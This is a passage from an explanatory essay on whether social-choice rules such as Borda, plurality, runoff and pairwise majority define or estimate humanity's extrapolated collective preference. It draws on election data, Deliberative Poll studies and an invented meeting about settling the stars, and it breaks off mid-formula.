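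The other assumption, that people do better than chance, is hard to check for extrapolated preferences. Researchers can measure how often forecasters are right about the price of electricity because the price is eventually known. They can't observe what humanity would want after full reflection, so they don't know whether today's respondents are right about it 60 percent of the time or 40 percent.

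Whether the theorem applies depends on whether people would agree after extrapolation. If everybody would favour the same option after learning more and thinking longer, their present disagreement is due to error, and each vote is evidence of the shared answer. The defining reading allows this too, because any sensible rule would choose the option that everyone wants. But if people would still disagree, a woman who votes for Settle may be right about what she would want even though her neighbour would want something else. A hundred such votes can be good evidence of what each voter would want without being evidence of a single correct option.

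### How a model of errors picks the rule

When there are more than two options, the estimating reading, unlike the defining reading, lets us derive the aggregation rule from assumptions about how people make mistakes. The method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the answer that would have made the observed votes most probable.

In the Mallows model, one true ranking exists, and each voter orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability, above one half. If a voter's answers form a cycle, the model draws them again. As Pitis and Zhang recount, Peyton Young proved in 1988 that Kemeny's rule picks the maximum-likelihood ranking under this model. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, counted over every pair of options and every voter.

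At the invented meeting, Kemeny's rule gives the ranking Wait, Stay, Settle. The 40 people who put Settle first disagree with it on two pairs each, the 35 who put Stay first disagree on one pair each, and the other 25 agree completely, for a total of 115 disagreements. The best ranking with Stay at the top has 145. If voters get each pair right with probability 0.6, each extra disagreement divides the probability of the votes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With 30 extra disagreements, the votes are about 190,000 times less probable if the Stay-first ranking is correct than if Kemeny's is.

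This would be overwhelming evidence if the model were right, but the model fits these votes badly. If Wait, Stay, Settle were the true ranking, the model would predict that about 13 people would choose the ranking Settle, Wait, Stay, but 40 did. It would also predict that about 40 people would choose one of the three rankings that nobody chose. The votes look more like those of three groups who want different things than like scattered errors around one true ranking.

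Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm extended Young's approach to other rules in 2005, proving that every scoring rule is the maximum-likelihood estimate under some model in which voters make independent errors of the same kind. If voters put the correct option first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, then for each option, multiplying these numbers across voters gives 2 raised to the power of its Borda score. The option most likely to be correct is therefore the Borda winner, which at the invented meeting is Wait. If the ratio is 2:1:1, the same calculation gives plurality, and the option most likely to be correct is Settle.

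If the rule only estimates the collective preference, someone who uses plurality is therefore assuming that second and third places carry no information about the right answer. That is a claim about people's errors, so researchers could in principle test it on questions with known answers. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that some rules are not maximum-likelihood estimates under any model of this kind, so researchers who use them need some other justification. One such rule is Copeland's, which ranks options by their results in one-to-one majority contests.

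The estimating reading can also conflict with treating everyone equally. Pitis and Zhang model voters who have seen different numbers of noisy samples of each option's quality. When there are two options and voters only say which is better, a voter who has seen four times as many samples of each option as another should count twice as much. Pitis and Zhang accept that such weighting raises concerns about fairness in national elections. The same concerns would apply to a study that claims to represent humanity, because an organiser who accepted the estimating reading would have a reason to give experts more votes.

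### Where values differ

An error model assumes a ground truth that people can be wrong about. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues call this assumption problematic and give the example of training AI models on human ratings of their answers. One rater may prefer a short answer and another a detailed one without either being mistaken.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover, and names CEV as perhaps the clearest statement of that idea. It describes a society as a group of people who may disagree fundamentally but can live together because they have norms, courts, legislatures and other ways to resolve conflicts. On this view, there is no reason to look for "the one true collective objective". The paper draws on the political philosopher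 Michael Walzer, who argues that people hold the whole detailed morality of their own culture and don't easily notice which parts other cultures share. If he is right, an error model that treats differences between cultures as noise would discard much of what people care about.

This is a strong objection to assuming a right answer before looking for one. But the paper's case rests largely on how existing societies work, and people who disagree now might agree more after extrapolation. The objection also doesn't refute the view that the rule defines the collective preference, because that view doesn't need a hidden goal either. Someone could agree that humanity has no shared objective and still ask what the Borda rule would choose from everyone's extrapolated preferences. The answer would be the result of a procedure, and people who lost under it would need some further reason to accept that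 result.

### Which reading CEV supports

On the whole, the 2004 paper supports the view that the rule defines the collective preference. Yudkowsky wants to set up the question so that approximating the answer is "a question of simple fact". He says he describes a detailed extrapolation of individual minds because he is defining what he wants to approximate. The median works the same way, since someone defines the quantity and others then estimate it. The AI also estimates a defined quantity when it estimates how many extrapolated people would agree with a proposition, because that share is a fact about the profile whatever rule anyone later applies.

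Yudkowsky also doesn't assume that a correct morality lies behind people's wishes. He expects the extrapolation to find any moral argument that would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, but he doubts that one exists. He thinks we will probably have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

Other passages are closer to the estimating reading. Yudkowsky warns that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. A programmer could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He also says it may be hard to find a process for which our volition "as defined, is what we intuitively want". Both remarks imply that a definition can be wrong. But a definition can be wrong because it departs from what people mean by a word, as when someone defines "typical income" as the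 highest income in town. Checking rules against what people mean excludes absurd ones, but it doesn't decide between Borda and pairwise majority.

His account of failure fits better with the view that the rule defines the collective preference. He would let the AI try a few definitions of "want" before concluding that humanity wants nothing in this sense, provided that it searches only for coherence and doesn't force people's wishes to agree. If the definitions were only ways of estimating a preference, their failure wouldn't show that the preference didn't exist.

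The paper is least clear about how to combine people's wishes, because Yudkowsky withdrew his rules for doing so and put no definite rule in their place. A researcher therefore has to supply part of the definition before treating CEV as a defined quantity.

### Weights instead of a single rule

The researcher doesn't have to supply one rule with complete confidence. Suppose we list several aggregation rules and give each rule *r* a weight *w*(*r*), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability that option X is the collective preference is then:

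P(X is the collective preference | data) = Σ *w*(*r*) × P(*r* chooses X from the extrapolated profile | data)

The sum runs over every rule *r* on the list. The weight is the researcher's confidence that *r* is the right rule. The second factor is an ordinary estimate of the probability, given what people said in the study, that their extrapolated preferences would lead *r* to choose X. This form of the equation assumes that learning more about those preferences would not change the weights.

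Fixing a single rule means giving it a weight of 1 and every other rule a weight of 0. Probability theory doesn't require this. A researcher could put 0.5 on the Borda rule, 0.3 on pairwise majority and 0.2 on plurality, and the equation would still give a definite answer. The relativity claim is that results bear on a collective preference only relative to some rule. It needs a small correction, because stated weights over several rules are enough.

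A researcher who states neither a rule nor weights gives no definite probability. Readers can still bound the total if they have the second factor for each rule. The total is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it lies between the smallest and the largest, whatever the weights.

If the rule defines the collective preference, the weights on different rules are harder to interpret. It would be odd to give a 70 percent probability to the claim that "typical income" really means the median, because there is no hidden fact about that. The weights could express uncertainty about which rule people ought to use, which rule the programmers of an AI will use, or which rule someone had in mind when they said "humanity would want X". A researcher might think that the Borda rule is fairest and still expect the programmers to choose pairwise majority, so anyone who assigns weights needs to say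 which kind of uncertainty they express.

If the rule only estimates the collective preference, probabilities are assigned to error models instead of rules, and each model gives a probability that X is the right answer. The votes can legitimately change the probabilities assigned to the models. For example, the hundred rankings from the invented meeting would give a researcher good reason to trust the Mallows model less. But those rankings could not show that the Borda rule is a fairer way to combine them than pairwise majority.

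## Which findings change with the rule and which do not

A researcher who can't decide between aggregation rules can apply several of them to the same answers and see which results change. In the invented meeting, 40 people ranked the options Settle, Wait, Stay; 35 ranked them Stay, Wait, Settle; and 25 ranked them Wait, Stay, Settle. Settle wins under plurality, Stay wins in a runoff, and Wait wins under both the Borda rule and pairwise majority.

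### How much a second place is worth

Plurality and the Borda rule are both scoring rules, which give points for each rank and pick the highest total. With three options, they differ only in how much a second place counts. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* points and a last place nothing. Plurality sets *s* at 0 and the Borda rule sets it at 0.5. The totals then depend only on how many people put each option in each place:

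| Option | First | Second | Last | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Wait | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25 + 75*s* |
| Stay | 35 | 25 | 40 | 35 + 25*s* |

When *s* is 0.2, all three options get 40 points. Below 0.2 the order is Settle, Stay, Wait, and above 0.2 it is Wait, Stay, Settle. The same hundred rankings therefore produce opposite orders, depending on whether a second place is worth slightly less or slightly more than a fifth of a first place.

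Some countries use scoring rules that fall close to this line. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, describe the system in the Pacific island nation of Nauru, where first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. If we rescale those points so that last place is worth 0 and first place 1, second place is worth 0.25. With these points, Wait would win narrowly, with 43.75 to 41.25 for Stay and 40 for Settle.

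No value of *s* makes Stay the sole winner, but Stay wins the runoff. Wait has the fewest first-place rankings and drops out, and all 25 of its supporters prefer Stay to Settle.

The participants' preferences are coherent. If we place the options on a line in the order Settle, Wait, Stay, each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favourite. Preferences that fit one shared line in this way are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they prevent majority cycles, because the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option. Counting from the Settle end, the 50th and 51st participants both favour Wait, which is the Condorcet winner. Single-peaked preferences ensure that pairwise majority produces a winner, but plurality or a runoff may still pick a different one.

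This happened in the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont (Todd and Volić, 2026, *BallotRank*). The Republican Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, but the Progressive Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers their votes. The Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the others head to head.

Rules can also disagree when majority preferences form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a cycle with 23 rankings of three options. The Borda rule, instant runoff and ranked pairs (which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle) each pick a different winner. The paper uses the example to argue that developers who train AI systems on many people's ratings should choose a rule deliberately.

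### What the answers show without a rule

The full list of rankings is the simplest finding that doesn't depend on a rule. Counts from that list don't depend on one either, because they describe individual rankings rather than what the group as a whole prefers. For example, 60 people put Settle last, nobody put Wait last, and 65 people prefer Wait to Stay.

It is easy to turn a count into a collective preference without noticing. That nobody put Wait last is a fact about the participants, but calling Wait the group's choice for that reason applies a possibly defensible scoring rule in which *s* is 1, so that a second place counts as much as a first.

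Summary statistics can also lose information. A common measure of disagreement about an option is the variance of its ranks, which is 0.96 for Settle, 0.75 for Stay and 0.19 for Wait. Settle is the most divisive option, but its variance would also be 0.96 if 60 people had put it first and 40 last. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) finds this problem in a survey about the 2017 French presidential election, where Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon both look highly divisive by variance alone. The paper adds two statistics to separate them. One shows which end of the scale most rankings are near, and the other shows how heavy the tail is toward the opposite end. With only three options, publishing the counts is simpler.

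Unanimous preferences come closer to a collective verdict. If everybody preferred Wait to Stay, Stay would get no first-place rankings, earn fewer Borda points than Wait, and lose to Wait head to head, so none of the four rules could choose it.

Some procedures can even choose an option when everyone prefers another. Suppose three people rank four options ABCD, DABC and CDAB. They vote on two options at a time, and the winner faces the next option. D beats A, then C beats D, then B beats C, each by two votes to one. B wins, although all three people prefer A to B.

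If participants rank the options before and after the meeting, researchers can also report who changed their minds. In the earlier example where second thoughts changed the plurality winner, it would be true under every rule that six people moved Wait above Settle and nobody did the reverse. Researchers need to match each person's two questionnaires to see this, because if 20 people moved Wait above Settle and 20 others did the reverse, the totals would not change.

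### Results that several rules share

A rule-independent finding is a result that holds under every aggregation rule in a stated set. If the set is plurality, runoff, Borda and pairwise majority, the rules don't all produce the same winner at the invented meeting. But if 11 of the Settle supporters had moved Wait to the top of their rankings, Wait would have 36 first places, Stay 35 and Settle 29. Wait would then win under all four rules, and under every scoring rule with *s* between 0 and 1. The organisers could report that Wait won without defending one rule against the others.

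Researchers would still have to name the set of rules, because almost any result follows from some rule. A rule that always chooses Settle is a function from preference profiles to choices, and so is one that copies the oldest participant. Requiring equal treatment of people, equal treatment of options, and respect for unanimous preferences would exclude these two rules, but not every unreasonable one. For example, a rule that chooses the option with the fewest first places, unless everybody prefers some other option to it, meets all three requirements and would choose Settle after the 11 people had moved. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, but to leave it out, researchers need to say what makes a rule worth including.

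A long list of rules can also make a result look more robust than it is. Todd and Volić's rule, BallotRank, adapts Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. They compare it with three established methods (minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze) in 16 real elections that had no Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, the three established methods always agreed with one another, but BallotRank agreed with them in only six elections. A researcher who tested only the established methods would have three matching results that were little more informative than one.

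Incomplete rankings add another choice, because the Borda rule has several versions for ballots that leave options out. Fox and Bruyns describe three. Suppose someone ranks only one of three candidates. In one version, that candidate gets 3 points and the others get none. In another, the candidate gets only 1 point. In the version Fox and Bruyns prefer, the candidate gets 3 points and the other two get 1.5 each, so that every ballot has the same point total.

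Their table of ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives lets us check whether this matters. About 30 percent of the 188,600 voters in the table ranked only one candidate. The Republican Nick Begich wins under all three versions of Borda and is also the Condorcet winner. The Democrat Mary Peltola wins under plurality and instant runoff. If the unassigned points are shared equally, the winner changes from Peltola to Begich when a second place is worth about 0.32 of a first. Begich's win under Borda is therefore a robust finding about this election, but the claim that Alaskans preferred him requires specifying a rule.

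### Combining reasons or conclusions

The rules discussed so far all combine people's rankings of the final options. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, and the result may then depend on whether they combine the reasons or the conclusions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit drew attention to this problem in 2002. *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) gives a minimal version with three people, which we can adapt to the meeting. Suppose everyone accepts that humanity should wait if and only if later generations will understand the risks much better and waiting will not destroy the chance to settle.

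| | Later generations will know more | Waiting keeps the chance open | Humanity should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but most people accept each reason and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Each question has only two answers, so plurality, runoff, Borda and pairwise majority all give the same inconsistent result.

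If the group votes only on the conclusion, it decides against waiting. Kopecky and Betz object that this only postpones the difficulty, because someone may ask the group for its reasons. The group could instead vote on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows from them, but it would then recommend waiting even though two of its three members think humanity should not wait.

How well each vote indicates extrapolated preferences depends largely on whether the reasons are factual. Suppose people support waiting only if they accept two reasons, both factual and true, and each person judges each reason correctly with probability 0.6, independently. About 36 percent of a large group will accept both, so the group will almost certainly vote against waiting, even though majorities will almost certainly accept each reason. Fully informed people would accept both and conclude that humanity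 should wait, so the votes on the reasons are the better guide. If one of the reasons were a value judgment, such as "we have no right to decide for later generations", people might still disagree about it after extrapolation, and this argument for combining the votes on the reasons would fail.

Kopecky and Betz simulated groups that vote on many connected statements. Majority votes were inconsistent mainly in very diverse groups, where people held many different combinations of views, and not in highly polarised ones. If a polarised group consists of two camps that each agree internally, the larger camp wins every vote, so the result is as consistent as that camp's own view. More evidence did not automatically make diverse groups consistent if it still left several views reasonable.

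Survey researchers face a related risk when they report the majority answer to each question separately. *Behavioural social choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, describes three hypothetical people who choose between gambles exactly as one psychological theory predicts. Their majority choices form a cycle, which that theory rules out and a rival theory predicts. Someone who saw only the majorities would conclude that the rival theory was right, although it describes none of the three people.

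### How often rules disagree in real data

For decades, theorists expected majority cycles to be common, but many of their calculations assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this assumption makes all the options exactly tied in the population, and that even tiny departures from that tie greatly change the predictions.

A reanalysis of eight presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, held from 1998 to 2005 with five candidates each, found almost no cycles. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each set of ballots to test whether small changes in turnout or counting would affect the results. In six of the elections, plurality, Borda and pairwise majority picked the same winner in more than 99 percent of samples. With random preferences, the figure would have been about 46 percent. Agreement was less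 certain in 1999. In 2005 plurality favoured a different candidate from the other two rules, and all three agreed in 2 percent or 63 percent of samples, depending on how the researchers interpreted candidates whom voters had left unranked.

Earlier studies had similar results. Feld and Grofman (1992), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?*, found a Condorcet winner in all 36 elections they examined, which were held by professional associations, unions and non-profit organisations in England and Ireland. Ordering the candidates by Borda score nearly always matched the majority ordering. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, found that a cycle was possible in only one of seven data sets. This second study is weaker evidence because voters had only marked the candidates they approved of, so the researchers had to reconstruct possible rankings.

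Newer studies cover far more elections. Todd and Volić counted how often a Condorcet winner exists in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections or polls | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 9 | 33 |

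The averages for online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. More than a quarter had none, partly because of ties, which are much more likely in small groups. Deliberative meetings such as the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI are more like the online polls than the elections because they have few participants and many options.

The rare cycles in large elections can depend on very few votes. In head-to-head comparisons from a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

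Outside the English-speaking countries, the main evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025). Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. Only the 2011 Peruvian presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Five of the 8,099 sets of three options in the data formed cycles.

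But rules can disagree even without cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 percent of cases. In parliamentary elections, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61 percent of cases under proportional representation, 68 percent under plurality and 82 percent under mixed systems. In 2010 the Dutch party D66 came sixth with 7 percent of the vote, but for each rival, more survey respondents preferred D66 than preferred the rival. The gaps between Condorcet winners and election results may also reflect strategic voting, because the researchers compared survey ratings with actual elections. Barbaro and Steiner simulated preferences over district candidates in the 2017 German election and also found frequent violations of the majority principle but no cycles.

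Plurality is usually the rule that differs from the others. McCune and McCune applied seven methods to more than 200 American elections and found that the choice of method mattered less often than theory suggests. Fox and Bruyns report that even the two methods that agreed least, plurality and one version of Borda, chose the same winner about 76 percent of the time. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections and reports that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agree overwhelmingly often.

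The differences also follow a pattern. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), plurality tends to elect more ideologically extreme candidates, while Borda often picks winners closer to the median voter than instant runoff or Condorcet methods do. In the simulations in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), Condorcet methods frequently elect the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, which instant runoff never does. "Wait" is this kind of option, with broad support but few enthusiasts.

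A study that records only each person's favourite therefore leaves out the information most likely to change the result. Its organisers can calculate a plurality winner, but no one can check from the data whether Borda or pairwise majority would produce the same winner.

### Why elections may be a poor guide to the far future

The election studies make it reasonable to expect that different rules will often give the same result for ordinary political choices. It is less clear that they would do so for choices about humanity's long-term future. *Perspectives on Preference Aggregation* lists as an open question when and why competing rules give the same outcome. Without an answer, it is hard to know whether the pattern found in elections extends to new subjects.

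Barbaro and Kurella partly explain why cycles are so rare. People rate parties lower the further those parties lie from their own position on a left–right scale, and this distance accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. Voters learn where the parties stand from years of campaigns and news coverage. Few people have a comparable scale for judging proposals to settle other star systems, and deliberation might or might not give them one. But preferences don't need to fit a single line perfectly to avoid cycles. In 83 percent of the elections, the researchers needed two or three dimensions to describe people's ratings, and cycles were still almost absent. Opinions about the far future may therefore need only a modest amount of shared structure to avoid cycles.

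The invented meeting shows that the rules can disagree even without cycles, and the number of options matters too. In 25 American city elections, Berker and colleagues found that the contests where every rule gave consistent rankings across different subsets of voters had few candidates. Parties and ballot requirements keep the number of candidates manageable, but nothing similar limits the possible futures that humanity could choose between. Unlike an option such as Stay, candidates can also adjust their policies to win wider support, which may help produce a candidate whom most rules would choose.

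A larger study won't solve the problem. Regenwetter and colleagues proved that as a random sample grows, the result of any scoring rule converges on its result for the whole population, provided that no options are tied there. If the rules disagree about the population, a larger sample is more likely to show that disagreement. A million people whose preferences were split in the same proportions as the hundred participants' would still produce three different winners.

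The evidence also concerns people's present preferences. Agreement between aggregation rules on those preferences is evidence about extrapolated preferences only if there is some reason to think reflection would not change the relevant parts of the preference profile.

### A test for a reported finding

A reader can test a reported finding in five steps:

1. Try to restate the finding as the number of people who gave a particular answer. The level of support for humanitarian aid in the South Korean poll passes this step, and needs no aggregation rule. "Participants favoured Settle" could mean several things, so it needs the remaining steps.
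2. Look for the full rankings. If the organisers published only a winner or an average, readers can't tell whether another rule would change the result.
3. List the rules that someone could seriously defend for this question. Include one that counts only first places, one that uses every rank and one that compares options in pairs, and apply each of them. If the participants also judged reasons, work out what follows from the majority view of each reason.
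4. If the rules agree, find the smallest number of people whose changed answers would break the agreement. After the 11 Settle supporters move to Wait, a single Wait supporter who switched to Stay would change the plurality winner. The weaker finding that Settle loses is safer, because at least five people would have to move Settle to the top before it won under any of the four rules.
5. If the rules disagree, add the rule to the claim, as in "Settle won under plurality", or report only what the rules have in common.

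## Does deliberation remove the need for a rule?

If everyone came to want the same thing after thinking for long enough, researchers could stop comparing aggregation rules, because any sensible rule would choose it. In 1986, the political theorist Jon Elster described this hope that "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". A weaker hope is that any remaining disagreement will be structured in a way that prevents majority cycles. Deliberative Polls like the one in South Korea provide evidence on both.

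### Do people come to agree?

*Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on agreement. It covers 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. The researchers looked for three ways group discussion might distort opinions: members might converge in order to fit in, drift toward the extreme they already leaned to, or follow their more advantaged members (men, the better educated and the better off). They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

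| Pattern | Share of group-issue pairs | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions within the group moved closer together | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme | 45.4% | Average moved 0.022 away from the extreme |
| The group's average moved toward the advantaged members' initial view | 44.7–48.5%, depending on the type of advantage | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 toward |

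The convergence is tiny. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, two people at opposite ends who each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle would reduce the standard deviation by slightly more than 0.013. Yet participants moved about a fifth of the scale on average, so they changed their minds considerably without getting much closer to one another.

Deliberative Polls don't ask participants for a joint decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues expect more convergence in meetings where organisers ask for consensus, but that convergence would be weaker evidence about extrapolated preferences, because some people would be giving way to the group.

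The results are reassuring about those three distortions, but they can't rule out an error shared by all the groups. A slanted briefing booklet could push every group in the same direction without making opinions more uniform or more extreme on average.

### Measuring orderly disagreement

Suppose a town has to choose between coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Someone who cares mostly about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares mostly about the environment ranks them wind, gas, coal. Their rankings are opposite, but they agree that the choice is between cost and the environment, and on where each option stands. If everyone thinks this way, their preferences are single-peaked.

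List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this "meta-agreement" and tested whether deliberation produces it. In a large group, somebody nearly always breaks the pattern, so they measured how close a group comes:

S = *m*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of people, and *m* is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings all fit a single line. If 80 people out of 100 fit the best line, S is 0.8.

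These scores can look more impressive than they are, because with three options and no ties, S cannot be lower than two thirds. Each person ranks one option last, so at least one option is last for no more than a third of the group. If we put that option in the middle of the line, everyone who doesn't rank it last fits. Even three people whose majority preferences form a cycle have a score of 0.67. The minimum is one third with four options and two fifteenths with five.

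### What changed over the weekend

The study used nine Deliberative Polls, which asked participants to rank three to five options on thirteen issues. Six polls for Texas electricity companies asked how to meet demand for power, and three of these also asked about broader goals such as low cost and reliable supply. The others concerned Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the regional airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses.

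The researchers expected deliberation to matter less on salient issues, those that had already received a lot of public attention. They sorted the issues by their own judgment of salience. The last column of the table shows the change in an adjusted score that runs from 0 at the minimum possible S to 1 when everyone fits.

| Salience | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change | Adjusted change |
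|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, revenue sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Moderate (electricity goals) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| High (airport, head of state, monarchy) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The largest increase in S was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.52 to 0.80. The options for that question had an obvious order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. But S also rose on the electricity questions, where participants had to work out an order for themselves.

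The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar issues is less certain. There were only three high-salience issues, and all had three options, so their scores had a high minimum. On the adjusted scale, the high-salience issues began at about 0.27 and the low-salience issues at 0.23, a much smaller gap than in the raw scores. Even after the adjustment, deliberation changed the two groups' scores by different amounts.

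People might also have become more orderly by copying the rankings of politicians they trusted. To test this, List and colleagues used factual quizzes on ten of the issues to split participants into a half that knew more at the end and a half that knew less. S rose by an average of 0.15 in the better-informed half and 0.05 in the other, and the better-informed half had the larger increase on all ten issues. This suggests that learning contributed, but it isn't conclusive, because people weren't randomly assigned to learn more and those who did may also have been more interested in the subject. Before the event, though, S differed by only about 0.03 between the two halves.

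The Australian poll shows how an average can hide differences between groups. Among the better informed, S rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but among the others it fell from 0.86 to 0.68. On the line that best fitted people's rankings before deliberation, a directly elected president stood between a president chosen by parliament and the Queen. Afterwards, the president chosen by parliament was in the middle, but many of the less informed still had rankings that fitted the old line.

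### An experiment within one poll

Between the first and last questionnaires, participants also received briefing materials and talked to family and friends. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, used the New Haven poll to separate the weekend's sessions from everything else. They randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. All 132 participants answered the questions before the event, after the first session and at the end. These are the values of S for revenue sharing:

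| Group | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first (68 people) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first (64 people) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

In the period when each group discussed the subject, its preferences became much more orderly and its Condorcet winner changed from state incentives for sharing to voluntary agreements between towns. The order of the topics was random, so this is good evidence that the sessions had an effect. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

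The sessions had little effect on the airport question. S started at about 0.8 in both groups and changed little. After the first session, it had risen more in the group that had not yet discussed the airport. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that the weekend changed less on the airport question because the public had already debated it.

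### No cycle, but still several winners

Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, because it only has to work for sets of preferences that fit a single line. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, under the same condition, choosing the median of people's favorite positions also gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

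These are advantages for someone who has already chosen pairwise majority, but the other rules can still give different results, as they did in the invented meeting on humanity's future.

Deliberation can even create a disagreement between rules while making preferences more orderly. Suppose a hundred people rank the three sources of power before and after a meeting:

| Ranking | Before | After |
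|---|---|---|
| Gas, Coal, Wind | 25 | 15 |
| Gas, Wind, Coal | 20 | 10 |
| Coal, Gas, Wind | 15 | 38 |
| Coal, Wind, Gas | 15 | 0 |
| Wind, Gas, Coal | 10 | 37 |
| Wind, Coal, Gas | 15 | 0 |

Before the meeting, S is 0.7, and gas wins under plurality, runoff, the Borda rule and pairwise majority. Afterwards, S is 1 because nobody puts gas last. But many people who liked gas now care more about cost or the environment, so coal wins under plurality and runoff, while gas still wins under the Borda rule and pairwise majority.

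The real polls contain a mild version of this pattern. List and colleagues also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen participants would have the same favourite. It fell on nine of the thirteen issues, and it tended to fall more where S rose more, although the correlation was weak (−0.31). In one Texas poll, S for electricity policies rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Over the same weekend, energy conservation's share of stated first preferences fell from 72 to 35 percent, which left it with 79 supporters against 69 for new coal plants. If six of the 79 had switched to coal, the plurality winner would have changed.

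Plurality and pairwise majority agreed on all thirteen issues, both before and after deliberation. This gives some support for the idea that the choice of rule rarely matters, but deliberation did not produce this agreement, since it existed beforehand. The published tables give only first preferences, so they don't show what the Borda rule would have chosen.

Deliberation also didn't remove any cycles at the top, since every issue had a Condorcet winner from the start. This isn't surprising, because even if all rankings were equally likely, a large group would lack a Condorcet winner only about 9 percent of the time with three options and 25 percent with five (List, Luskin and colleagues 2006, an earlier version of the paper). The polls therefore show that deliberation can strengthen a protection against cycles, but they show this only for issues that already had a Condorcet winner.

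### When discussion makes preferences less orderly

Meta-agreement is demanding. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises an objection from *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012). For everyone's views to fit on one line, people must understand the line in the same way, and the reasons at its two ends must exclude each other. Someone who accepts both reasons may start to value a balance between them, which adds another dimension. At a meeting about the far future, for example, a participant could easily believe both that settling other planets protects humanity and that later generations should decide for themselves.

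Computer simulations suggest that deliberation could also do harm. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members could be indifferent between options. Deliberation tended to bring their preferences closer to being "single-plateaued", which is like single-peaked except that a person can have several equally good favourites next to one another. This structure makes coherent group preferences possible when people can express indifference. But when the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences.

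Sahrani repeated part of this work with 51 simulated people, three options and no ties. In the model, people take turns to announce their rankings. Each listener then adopts the ranking *r* that minimises

√(*b* × *d*(own ranking, *r*)² + (1 − *b*) × *d*(announced ranking, *r*)²)

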